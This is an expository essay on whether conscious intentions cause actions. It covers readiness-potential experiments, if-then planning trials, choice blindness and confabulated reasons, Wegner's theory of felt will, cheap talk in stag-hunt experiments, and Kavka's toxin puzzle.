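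Schurger and colleagues tested this by interrupting people with clicks while they waited to move spontaneously, and asking them to respond to each click as fast as they could. If activity drifts up and down, some clicks should arrive when it is already near the threshold, and people should respond to these more quickly. The recordings did show a build-up before the fastest responses but not before the slowest. On this account, the brain commits to moving when this activity crosses the threshold, at about the time people report becoming aware of an intention.

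The model undermines the claim that an unconscious decision comes first, but it doesn't show that the awareness has any effect. Crossing the threshold could produce the awareness and the movement separately.

### Picking a moment and making a choice

Libet thought his findings might apply to all consciously intended acts. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* argues that his task was too unusual for that. Participants had no reason to flex at one moment instead of the next, and their instructions to be spontaneous discouraged them from thinking about when to do it. Their choice was like a shopper's choice among identical tins of soup. Someone deciding whether to accept a job, or whether to cheat on her taxes, isn't indifferent between the options and will often reason about them first.

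In 2019, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences. Participants pressed a button to choose between two charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity would receive $1,000, and in others the charities would share the money equally whatever the participant pressed. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent, or at least much weaker, before the ones that mattered. The readiness potential that Libet recorded may therefore be a feature of arbitrary choices. If so, it can't show that an unconscious decision precedes choices that people make for reasons, though other unconscious processes might precede them.

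### Telling people to make a plan

Libet's participants had proximal intentions, to move right away, whereas trials of if-then plans concern distal intentions, such as Ruth's on Monday evening. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguished a general aim, "I intend to do X", from a plan that ties the aim to a cue, "When situation Y arises, I will do X". In Mathieson's example, a man feels bad about ignoring a homeless man outside his supermarket. He resolves that if someone is sitting there next Saturday, he will ask before going in whether they would like something to eat. That Saturday he sees the homeless man, remembers his resolution, and asks.

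One trial that Mathieson describes measured whether students did at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise during the following week. Of the students who received no help, 29 per cent did. Information about how exercise reduces the risk of heart disease raised this to 39 per cent, and adding an if-then plan raised it to 91 per cent. This comparison does not show how well a plan would have worked without the information.

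A trial of breast self-examination gave a similar result. Among women who strongly intended to examine themselves within a month, all of those who had made a specific plan did so, compared with 53 per cent of those who hadn't. Baumeister and colleagues stress that researchers assigned the women to the two groups at random. If the women had chosen whether to plan, the more organised ones might have been more likely to both plan and do the examination. Both groups intended to examine themselves, so the trial shows the effect of adding a plan to an intention, but not what women with no intention would have done. Self-examination is also private, so researchers have to rely on what the women tell them.

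In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium to large. A more recent meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests and found average effects of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the type of outcome. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal.

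### Whether the plan has to be conscious

Mele argues that these trials are good evidence that conscious intentions are sometimes among the causes of actions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, apart from the instruction to plan. The people who received the instruction consciously formed plans, and many more of them acted than people who did not receive it. Mele thinks the best explanation is that their conscious plans helped to cause what they did. He qualifies this with "or their physical correlates", because no experiment can separate a conscious intention from the brain state that accompanies it, so the exclusion argument remains a question for philosophers.

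The obvious reply is that the plan caused people to act and being conscious of it did not. Mathieson emphasises that everyone who made a plan was conscious of doing so, but this weakens the evidence, because the trials varied the plan and the consciousness together. Separating their effects would require a group with unconscious plans, and no trial had one. Mathieson says he knows of no experiment showing that people form and carry out such plans just as well unconsciously, but these trials don't show that they would do worse.

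Mathieson's own answer relies on a particular meaning of "conscious". A state is access conscious if it is available for guiding speech and action, which he understands as having an enhanced functional role, so that it is more likely to produce its usual effects. He concludes that being access conscious made the plans more effective. On this definition, though, a more effective plan counts as more conscious whatever the explanation, so his conclusion is close to true by definition. Davidson showed that "the cause of B caused B" can describe a real causal relation, but nobody would run a trial to confirm it. Mathieson's argument does bear on the view of the sceptics David Oakley and Peter Halligan, who also claim that access consciousness does nothing. It doesn't show whether a plan works better when a person is aware of it.

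Sceptics sometimes go further and say that an unconscious intention would have produced the same action, so the conscious one was not a cause. Mele rejects this because, as with Ruth's promise and the hidden car keys, something can be a cause even if a backup would have had the same effect. This refutes the sceptics' inference, but it doesn't show whether the conscious plan was the cause or only the backup.

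A better defence is that conscious thought is needed to make the plan, even if it isn't needed to carry it out. Baumeister and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in single words unconsciously but apparently not whole sentences. If that is right, a student could hardly follow an instruction to complete the sentence "When I finish my last class on Thursday, I will…" without thinking about it consciously. The causal chain would then be

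instruction → conscious thought → plan → action

and the conscious thought would be a cause of exercising on Thursday even if the student never thought about the plan again.

This fits Gollwitzer's explanation of why plans work. He holds that once a person has tied an action to a cue, meeting the cue sets off the action quickly and without needing conscious intent. The trials therefore support a role for conscious thought when people make plans, but not for a conscious intention at the moment of acting, the only moment Libet studied. Someone could accept every result from the trials and still believe that people become aware of their proximal intentions too late to affect their movements. They would have to give up the much broader claim that conscious thinking never influences what people do.

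### What the instruction changes

Researchers in a trial control the instructions people receive, not the plans they form. Asking a student to choose a time and place may also draw her attention to exercise, remind her of it, or make her want to please the researchers.

instruction → plan → action

instruction → wish to please → action

If both routes operate, the difference between 39 and 91 per cent is their combined effect. On Gollwitzer's account, better memory is a mediator, since a plan works partly because the cue brings it to mind. But being asked about exercise might keep it in people's minds for a week even without a plan, and that would be a rival explanation.

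Researchers can test rival explanations by giving the comparison group something else to think about. Baumeister and colleagues describe a study in which Pham and Taylor asked some students to imagine getting a very high exam grade, and others to imagine studying hard and answering the questions. Both groups thought about the exam, but only those who imagined studying got significantly better grades. In a golf study by Woolfolk and colleagues, people who pictured a successful putt improved dramatically compared with those told only to picture putting, while people who pictured a near miss got worse. Attention to golf can't easily explain these opposite results. A wish to please doesn't explain them well either, unless some participants thought the researchers wanted them to miss. In both studies, behaviour depended on what people had imagined, a kind of sensitivity that the unnerved climber's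 hand lacked.

For declared intentions, one side effect matters more than the others. Mathieson describes the participants as both forming and reporting their plans. If a student writes "after my last class on Thursday" on a form and hands it in, she has declared her intention to someone. She might then exercise because she has a plan or because she would be embarrassed not to. Four groups would help to distinguish these:

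| Group | Makes an if-then plan | Tells the researchers what she will do |
|---|---|---|
| Private plan | Yes | No |
| Public plan | Yes | Yes |
| General announcement | No | Yes, but not when or where |
| Comparison | No | No |

If the private plan worked as well as the public one, declaring it would have added little. The same would be true of the plan's details if the general announcement worked as well as the public plan. The researchers would need to measure exercise without asking the students in the private group about their plans.

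### Stronger intentions and smaller changes in behaviour

If-then plans usually build on an existing intention. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran studied how strengthening the intention itself affects behaviour. They found 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions, then measured their behaviour. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

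So when intentions are changed, behaviour tends to change afterwards, though by less. If the treatments affected behaviour only through intentions, and the relationship was roughly linear, then strengthening an intention by one standard deviation would change behaviour by 0.36/0.66, or about 0.55 standard deviations. Random assignment plays the same role in this calculation as the coin that decided whether Ruth would speak. The estimate will be wrong if the treatment also affects behaviour in some other way. A leaflet might give people the gym's opening hours, which would help those who already intended to go and make the estimate too high. Or it might frighten people out of going, which would make the estimate too low.

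Webb and Sheeran included only experiments with a statistically significant increase in intention, and some of these will have reached significance partly by luck. So 0.66 is probably somewhat too large, which makes the estimate of 0.55 too small.

People may intend to exercise more but forget, be too busy, or follow an old habit, which would explain part of the gap between intention and action. An if-then plan addresses these problems by giving people a cue to act on. The exercise trial fits this interpretation, since deciding when and where to exercise had a much larger effect on students than the modest one of being told why exercise was good for them.

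### Changing an intention without bypassing the person

A critic could say that none of these treatments really intervenes on an intention, because none cuts the intention off from the person's own reasoning, as a surgical intervention would. Kaiserman reports that Campbell sees this requirement itself as the problem. Campbell's *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology* also asks how reasons can be causes at all, and a surgical intervention would remove the part of the process that makes an intention a response to reasons.

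Suppose a neuroscientist could install an intention to exercise on Thursday in a student who saw nothing good about exercising. The student might drop it as soon as she asked herself why she was going. If she couldn't drop it, it would be more like a compulsion. We would learn little from either result about students who intend to exercise because they think it is worthwhile. This problem would remain even if experimenters overcame the practical difficulty of changing a single mental state at a time.

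The trials suggest a way around this problem. Random assignment decides which students receive the instruction, but a student who receives it still chooses Thursday because she has no classes that afternoon, so her reasoning is part of how the instruction leads to the plan. The researchers need the assignment to be independent of her other reasons for exercising, which randomization ensures, but they don't need to suspend those reasons. An investigator can therefore still use do(I = 1) to say what a causal claim means without performing such an intervention on a person.

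This method no longer guarantees that everyone in the group has the intended state of mind. Eronen, in *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation*, argues that we currently lack the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from interventions that are both soft and fat-handed. Softness alone seems manageable, since the calculation from Webb and Sheeran's figures allows for treatments that only nudge people's intentions. The more serious problem is that a treatment may be fat-handed, changing several things at once, which is why the choice of comparison groups matters so much.

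Eronen also argues that findings about groups don't allow conclusions about what causes what in an individual. This is true if the conclusion has to be certain, but a trial can still put limits on the probability that a plan caused a person's action. If the exercise figures of 39 and 91 per cent are exact, and planning never prevents anyone from exercising, then 39 per cent of students would exercise with or without a plan, 52 per cent only with one, and 9 per cent in neither case. For a student who planned and exercised, the probability that she wouldn't have exercised without the plan is then 52/91, or about 0.57. If planning does put some students off, the probability could be higher, up to 61/91, or about 0.67.

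In the self-examination trial, every woman with a strong intention and a plan examined herself, so planning can't have put any of them off. The trial therefore gives a single figure, 0.47, for the probability that a woman in that group wouldn't have examined herself without the plan. If she said she had done it because of her plan, and meant that she wouldn't have done it otherwise, she would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

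She might instead mean that she was following the plan when she examined herself, which may be true even if she would have examined herself anyway on some other day. According to the review *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell*, Campbell's 2020 book accepts that randomised trials can establish general causal claims about the mind, but argues that interventions don't capture everything in our concept of causation.

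## Reasons given for choices that were never made

The self-examination trial can't show whether a particular woman is right about why she acted. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to ask individual people to explain choices they had not made, so any explanation they gave had to be wrong. In most cases people gave one, apparently without noticing anything odd.

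### The wrong photograph

An experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points to the one they find more attractive. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides one across the table. The participant picks it up and explains the choice. But on some trials, the experimenter has hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and slides across the face the participant rejected.

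Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, three of which involved a swap. They explained their choices for those three pairs and for three ordinary ones. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had as long as they liked.

Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped pictures. Including these later detections, participants noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps. Those with unlimited time noticed more, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. When the researchers described such an experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted a swap.

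Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, confident and emotional as the rest. Some of the reasons given after a swap were certainly invented, as when a participant who had chosen a blonde praised the dark hair of the woman in the photograph. Others must have been about the original choice, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said he chose her because she smiled. Many could have applied to either face.

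In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), a follow-up with 80 people, Johansson, Hall and colleagues looked for subtler differences by counting hedges, pauses, laughter and types of word. People who talked for up to a minute used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives about faces they had actually chosen. But neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005, and with about fifty comparisons, two or three would probably reach statistical significance by chance.

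### What the swap shows about reasons

If an explanation reports what attracted the participant, the graph is a fork:

choice ← features that attracted her → explanation

The swap is an intervention on the card in her hand. It comes after the choice, so it can't change the choice or its causes. If she then mentions dark hair that only the rejected woman has, her explanation has a different source:

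choice ← features that attracted her

card in hand → explanation

In such a case, the swap stops the features that attracted her from causing her explanation. It doesn't change what caused her choice, and she may well have chosen the blonde woman for her hair. The experiment therefore shows that people can be wrong about their reasons, but it doesn't show that they choose without any.

Johansson and colleagues mention the more radical possibility that people usually invent their explanations of real choices too. Their reason is that these explanations sound like the ones people give for choices they never made. But a tourist who makes up directions may sound just like a resident who knows the way. The similarity shows only that fluency and confidence are poor evidence that an explanation is true.

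An explanation that someone works out afterwards may still be accurate. Sharlow, in *Yes, We Have Conscious Will*, imagines reaching for a glass of water without thinking about it and saying a moment later that he was thirsty. He may have inferred this from indirect evidence, much as people infer a car accident from broken glass and tyre marks, and he may be right. On this view, the experimenter who swaps the cards is planting false evidence, which is a good reason not to treat the error rate as typical. But even in an ordinary trial, the card shows the participant only which face she chose. If she infers her reasons from it, she could still be wrong about why she chose that face.

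### Noticing and saying so

Other researchers have found choice blindness in many kinds of choice, as Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, but detection rates vary widely. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 per cent of those between sad ones. Participants in an eyewitness study, *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, noticed 19 per cent of changes at once and 61 per cent at some point. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61 per cent of the questionnaire answers that researchers had altered, mostly supposing that they had misread a statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

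The large gap between immediate and later detection in the eyewitness study could mean that people notice a change and keep quiet, or that they become suspicious only when someone asks. A participant who knows she is holding the wrong photograph and explains it anyway is being polite or playing along. Her explanation isn't sincere, so it isn't evidence of whether sincere explanations are accurate.

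Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that people's pupils dilated more after a swap whether or not they reported it, and concluded that people generally detect the mismatch but hesitate to mention it. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Participants may have felt freer to speak up, or they may have trusted their own memory more than the card. Someone who only faintly remembers two strangers' faces has good reason to believe the card unless she suspects a trick.

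Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. That is probably too strong, since someone too embarrassed to mention the swap might also be too embarrassed to admit noticing it. But some participants reacted to the truth with disbelief, which is hard to explain if they had known all along. A person's pupils might also respond to a mismatch the person isn't conscious of. Some of the invented explanations were therefore probably sincere, but the original detection rate of 26 per cent is not a reliable basis for estimating how many.

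### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

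position → choice

beliefs about what makes stockings good → explanation

The study removes the arrow from the stockings' position to the explanation, while leaving the arrow from position to choice. A shopper who said that her pair had a finer knit was wrong about the stockings, but she wasn't necessarily wrong about her reason. Position may have made the last pair look finer, and this impression may have led her to choose it:

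position → impression of quality → choice

In that case she correctly named a mediator but didn't know what had produced it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that the study tests people's knowledge of what caused their decision, not their knowledge of the deciding itself. The shopper may know that she was trying to find the best pair. Her aim is distinct from the influences on her judgement, and a declared intention normally states only the aim.

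In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". This raised the average frequency of certain linked answers to later questions, such as "Tide" when they were asked to name a detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. When explaining their answers, the students hardly ever mentioned the words and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". If memorising the pairs never stopped anyone from giving a linked answer, half of the students who gave one would have done so anyway, and the reason they stated may be correct. For the others, it may be part of the explanation, since the words were unlikely to bring to mind a brand they had never heard of. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may often have been right to think that something else influenced them more.

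People sometimes reverse cause and effect when they explain their own judgments. In one experiment, students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version disliked his looks, accent and mannerisms much more, although these were essentially the same in both. They insisted that these features had made them dislike him, but the experiment shows that their dislike of him had affected how they judged the features.

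Nisbett and Wilson argue that people make all these mistakes because, when they say what influenced them, they rely on general theories about what would plausibly influence anyone. If so, outsiders with the same theories should give the same answers. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to judge a job applicant from a file. They varied whether the file mentioned the applicant's good looks, an excellent academic record, a spilled cup of coffee or a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women then said how these factors had affected their judgements, and outsiders who had not seen the file guessed the effects. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

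| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she is | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How intelligent she is | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For the top three judgements, readers and outsiders made much the same mistakes, which is good evidence of a common cause:

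readers' reports ← shared theory → outsiders' guesses

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation includes no causal link from the actual influences to the readers' reports. When the readers judged intelligence, their reports were accurate, but so were the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson infer that the readers were again using a theory, this time a correct one. The figures don't establish that, because a reader who knew what influenced her would also agree with an outsider who guessed correctly.

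Each correlation also compares averages for only five factors. If one reader was charmed by the spilled coffee and another was put off, both could report their reactions correctly, but their answers would cancel out in the average. So the experiment can't show whether individual readers knew how the coffee had affected them.

In another study, most people who watched a film with the projector out of focus correctly said that this hadn't affected their ratings, but most of those who heard a power saw outside wrongly said that the noise had. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. This may have biased the results less than one would expect, because their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong. They acknowledge that their studies don't rule out people reporting such processes accurately in some conditions, for example if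 they were trained to pay attention and interrupted in the middle of a decision.

### The feeling of having done it

The psychologist Daniel Wegner extended this kind of argument from people's reasons to their feeling of having willed an act. He proposed that the feeling comes from an inference that one's thought caused the act, which people make when three conditions hold:

- *Priority.* The thought comes shortly before the act.
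- *Consistency.* The act fits the thought.
- *Exclusivity.* No other cause is apparent.

Wegner imagines someone who always thinks of a tree branch moving just before it moves. She might well come to feel that she was moving it. The feeling would disappear if the branch moved before she thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if she saw a squirrel jump off the branch.

*When consciousness matters* (Nahmias, 2002) describes an experiment in which Wegner arranged these conditions artificially, especially priority. Participants came to think they had controlled a computer mouse when they hadn't. The opposite mistake occurs in facilitated communication, in which a helper holds a disabled person's hand over a keyboard. Helpers sincerely believe the other person is composing the messages, but tests have shown that the content comes from the helpers.

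*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports another mistake of this kind, in which people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted after reaching it through an incorrect movement. They seem to have judged what they had chosen partly by how their hands had moved, which fits Wegner's idea that people infer their own agency from clues.

Wegner's general picture resembles the steam whistle hypothesis, with the addition of a feeling that depends on how the thought and the act appear to be related:

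thought ← unconscious processes → act

thought → feeling of willing ← act

In the mouse experiment, the participant's thought didn't cause the movements, because the participant wasn't in control of them. This doesn't show that thoughts never cause acts, but it does show that people can feel they willed an act that their thought didn't cause. Facilitated communication shows that people can also produce an act without feeling that they willed it.

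Nahmias argues that Wegner has mistaken exceptions for the rule. A thought can cause an act on some occasions even if it doesn't on others. Acts without the feeling of will, such as moving the pointer on a Ouija board, may also be produced differently from ordinary intentional acts, so they needn't show how ordinary ones work. Wegner's earlier research showed that trying not to think about something can make people think about it more. Nahmias observes that this suggests conscious efforts do have effects, even if these are unintended.

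Nahmias also objects that most of Wegner's examples concern thoughts immediately before an act. Like Libet's experiments, these examples do not address the role of earlier plans.

Scholars dispute whether Wegner meant to deny that conscious thoughts cause actions. Mele and many others read him that way, and Wegner did write that "the real causes of human action are unconscious". Marvan (2021), in *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?*, replies that Wegner was claiming only that the feeling of will is an unreliable guide to what caused an act. When Wegner asked in 2003 whether his theory meant that conscious thought doesn't cause action, he answered, "It does not mean this at all." Marvan admits that Wegner's main diagram suggests otherwise.

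Marvan's reading makes Wegner more consistent and credits him with the claim that his experiments actually support, though it requires explaining away some of his boldest sentences. According to Marvan, Wegner thought that the way to find out whether conscious intentions matter was to compare how people behave with and without them. This comparison tests whether thoughts cause actions, which can't be tested by asking people how an action felt.

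### Saying it beforehand

All these mistakes concern past choices and acts. A person who declares an intention beforehand can't fit her words to a finished act, but she could still be relying on a mistaken theory about herself. Nisbett and Wilson asked students how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. An assurance of "no permanent damage" made no difference to their answers, yet students who hadn't seen it tended to say it would have made them more willing.

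Those students were predicting an influence, whereas someone who declares an intention is usually deciding what to do. A participant might announce, before seeing any faces, that she will choose whichever woman has darker hair. An experimenter could then edit the photographs to swap the two women's hair colours and see whether her choice changed with the hair colour. If it did, she would have correctly stated what her choice depended on, even if announcing it had made no difference.

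## Announcing a move, or intending one for a reward: the stag hunt and Kavka's toxin

In many situations, the person who hears an announcement also has to act, and each person's best choice depends on what the other does. An announcement is cheap talk if it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and binds no one. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that even when two people would both gain from cooperating, cheap talk about cooperating may give no information about what either of them will do.

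### Two hunters

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) tell Aumann's example as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who must each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them. A hunter who goes after rabbits always catches some, and does slightly better if the other isn't hunting them too. In each cell of the table, Artemis's payoff comes first.

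| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, because neither could do better by changing only her own choice. So is both hunting rabbits. Hunting stag together gives each of them more, but hunting stag is risky. If p is the probability that Calliope hunts stag, Artemis can expect 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting rabbits, so stag is better only if p is above 7/8.

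Now suppose Artemis can speak first and says, "I will hunt stag." If she means it, she wants Calliope to believe her, because she will then get 9 instead of 0. If she secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to believe her, because she will then get 8 instead of 7. She would say the same thing whatever she planned, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it. A tally like the one Ruth's colleague kept would be useless here, since Artemis would announce a stag hunt every morning but hunt stag on only some mornings.

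### When an announcement is credible

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that an announcement can have:

- It is *self-committing* if, once the speaker thinks that the listener believes it, her best course is to do what she said.
- It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then.

In one of their examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and Susan tells him which restaurant she is driving to. Her announcement has both properties. If she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects to find him there, so she has good reason to go. If she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want him to believe her.

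The announcement "I will work hard" has neither property in a prisoner's dilemma, where each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Susan would like Roberto to believe she will work hard, but his belief gives her no reason to do so.

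"I will hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signalling. Aumann argued that the announcement isn't credible because it isn't self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of his argument but suspected that talking would still help the hunters a good deal.

### How the words could cause the hunt

Suppose that Artemis hasn't yet decided what to hunt. She says "stag", expects Calliope to believe her and to hunt stag in response, and therefore finds that stag is now the better choice for her too:

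announcement → what Artemis thinks Calliope expects → the reply Artemis predicts → Artemis's hunt

The first mediator is a second-order belief, a belief about what the other player expects. The announcement reports an intention and, as Farrell and Rabin note, also changes the speaker's own incentives.

Artemis and Calliope choose at the same time, so Artemis responds to the reply she predicts, not to Calliope's actual reply. If the wind carried Artemis's words away without her noticing, she would still hunt the stag and would probably go hungry. An investigator testing this route from her words to her hunt would therefore have to change what Artemis thinks Calliope heard. Changing only what Calliope hears would test the announcement's effect on Calliope instead.

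The payoffs don't guarantee that any of this happens. Farrell and Rabin point out that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker's messages are unrelated to what she will do. Neither has a reason to change, because meaningless messages aren't worth listening to, and there is no point in choosing words carefully for someone who ignores them. Let M be 1 if Artemis says "stag" and 0 if she says "rabbits", and let A be 1 if she hunts stag. In a babbling equilibrium,

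P(A = 1 | do(M = 1)) = P(A = 1 | do(M = 0)) = P(A = 1)

Artemis's hunt doesn't depend on what she says. Both hunters might hunt stag every day because each trusts the other to follow a local custom. If Artemis also says "stag" every morning out of habit, we could distinguish them from two hunters who rely on the announcement only by changing what she says.

Farrell and Rabin think babbling is unrealistic when people share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. In the stag hunt the speaker may have a reason to lie, so we need an experiment to find out whether people listen.

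### Testing Aumann's argument

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, paid people in Barcelona to play games with the structure of Aumann's. Two players earned 90 pesetas each if both cooperated (the equivalent of hunting stag) and 70 each if neither did. A lone defector earned 80, and a lone cooperator earned 0, 10 or 50, depending on the version. Charness formed new pairs for each of ten rounds. One member of each pair marked on a form which move he or she intended to make, and then both players chose their moves.

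He compared this with games in which nobody announced anything and games in which the sender chose a move before filling in the form. He also ran a prisoner's dilemma with announcements to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written.

| Condition | Senders announced cooperation | Senders cooperated after announcing it | Receivers cooperated after hearing it | Both cooperated, in all pairs |
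|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce, then choose | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Choose, then announce | 82% | 57% | 56% | 38% |
| No announcement | – | – | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, announce then choose | 79% | 10% | 8% | 2% |

In the stag hunt, letting one player announce a move before choosing raised the rate of mutual cooperation from 16 to 86 per cent, which is strong evidence against the claim that such announcements have no effect. The amount a lone cooperator stood to lose made little difference. Senders usually broke their word in the prisoner's dilemma, so a habit of keeping it can't alone explain why they cooperated in the stag hunt.

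These figures show the effect of allowing an announcement, but they don't directly show the effect of what the announcement said, because the senders chose their own words. A sender's words may have led her to cooperate, or she may already have been inclined to cooperate and needed only a way to reassure the other player.

Reversing the order helps a little. Once a sender has chosen her move, her announcement comes too late to cause it. The economist Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument was compelling in this case but not when people speak first. Senders did cooperate much less often when they chose first. But the receivers knew the order, and a sender who expected them to be suspicious had less reason to cooperate. A sender could also have cooperated because she planned to announce it and hoped the receiver would believe her. Her plan to make the announcement would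 then have influenced her choice, although the announcement itself couldn't have.

The result also rests on only six groups of six people. Two groups cooperated almost all the time, and two soon nearly stopped cooperating. The difference between the two orders is barely significant on the most cautious statistical test, and Charness couldn't distinguish the results under the reversed order from those with no announcements.

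Even when senders chose their moves before making their announcements, the announcements predicted the moves. Senders who announced cooperation had chosen it 84 times out of 147, while those who announced defection had chosen cooperation only once out of 33. This goes against Aumann's claim that the announcements carry no information, though some of the difference may come from pooling groups that cooperated with groups that didn't. The announcements here were evidence of the moves but not their cause, like Ruth's sentence when it is only a report.

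### Agreements that people broke

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports an experiment in Manchester that gave Aumann more support. Both players announced their intentions by computer before choosing. In one game, a defector earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so a player who planned to defect gained nothing by convincing the other that she would cooperate. When both players announced cooperation in this game, both cooperated in 137 of 148 cases. In a game with Aumann's structure, where defectors do gain from being believed, both cooperated in only 32 of 130 such cases. People behaved much the same in the two games when they couldn't communicate, so the small difference in payoffs seems to have reduced cooperation mainly by making announcements less credible.

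Charness then tried the same Aumann-type payoffs in Barcelona, with one sender and a paper form, and both players cooperated in 84 per cent of pairs, so the payoffs alone can't explain what happened in Manchester. The number of people who speak may also matter. Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, found that online players reached the better outcome 20 per cent of the time without messages, 90 per cent when one player sent a message and 51 per cent when both did. When both sent messages, players tended to cooperate only if both proposed it, which they did in 62 per cent of pairs. This explains why agreements are harder to reach when both people speak, but not why people in Manchester broke the agreements they had reached.

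Charness suggests that different populations may have different beliefs about what other people believe. This would fit the causal chain from Artemis's words to her hunting stag. If she thinks Calliope is a sceptic, saying "stag" doesn't make her expect Calliope to hunt stag, so it gives her no reason to hunt stag herself. The same words could therefore lead to cooperation in one population but not in another, even with the same payoffs.

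Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström, in *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, studied announcements by one player in eight games and found direct evidence that the messages significantly affected beliefs as well as behaviour. Senders used the messages both to coordinate and to deceive.

Agranov also tried a stag hunt in which only one of the players would gain from cooperating. The better outcome occurred in 2 per cent of pairs without messages and 27 per cent with a message from one player. Pairs still made the moves that the message indicated at least 80 per cent of the time, but fewer than half of the senders proposed cooperating. The low rate of cooperation was therefore mostly due to how few senders proposed it, rather than to announcements losing their influence.

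### A million dollars for an intention

Announcing a stag hunt can help Artemis form an intention because it changes what she expects to gain by hunting stag. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines rewarding an intention without changing the value of the action. Suppose an eccentric billionaire shows Ruth a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight tonight she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will pay a million dollars into her account tomorrow morning. A reliable brain scanner will determine whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and she is free to change her mind.

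It sounds like easy money, and if the billionaire were paying for a declaration, it would be. Ruth can say "I will drink the toxin" at midnight whatever she means to do. The trouble begins when she tries to intend it:

1. By tomorrow afternoon, the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that.
2. She will then have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it.
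3. She knows this tonight, so she expects not to drink it.
4. To intend to drink it, she must be settled on drinking it, and she can't be if she is planning to change her mind.

She would happily drink the toxin if she had to drink it to get the million, so fear of being ill isn't what stops her from forming the intention. The contract forbids her from giving herself a separate incentive, such as hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink, and from using hypnosis or arranging to forget the relevant facts. She can only grit her teeth and repeat that she will drink it, but these declarations don't produce an intention.

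Kavka argues that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the action. The prize gives Ruth a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it. He compares this with belief. A bribe can give someone an excellent reason to want to believe that the earth is flat, but it doesn't produce the belief because it isn't evidence for it.

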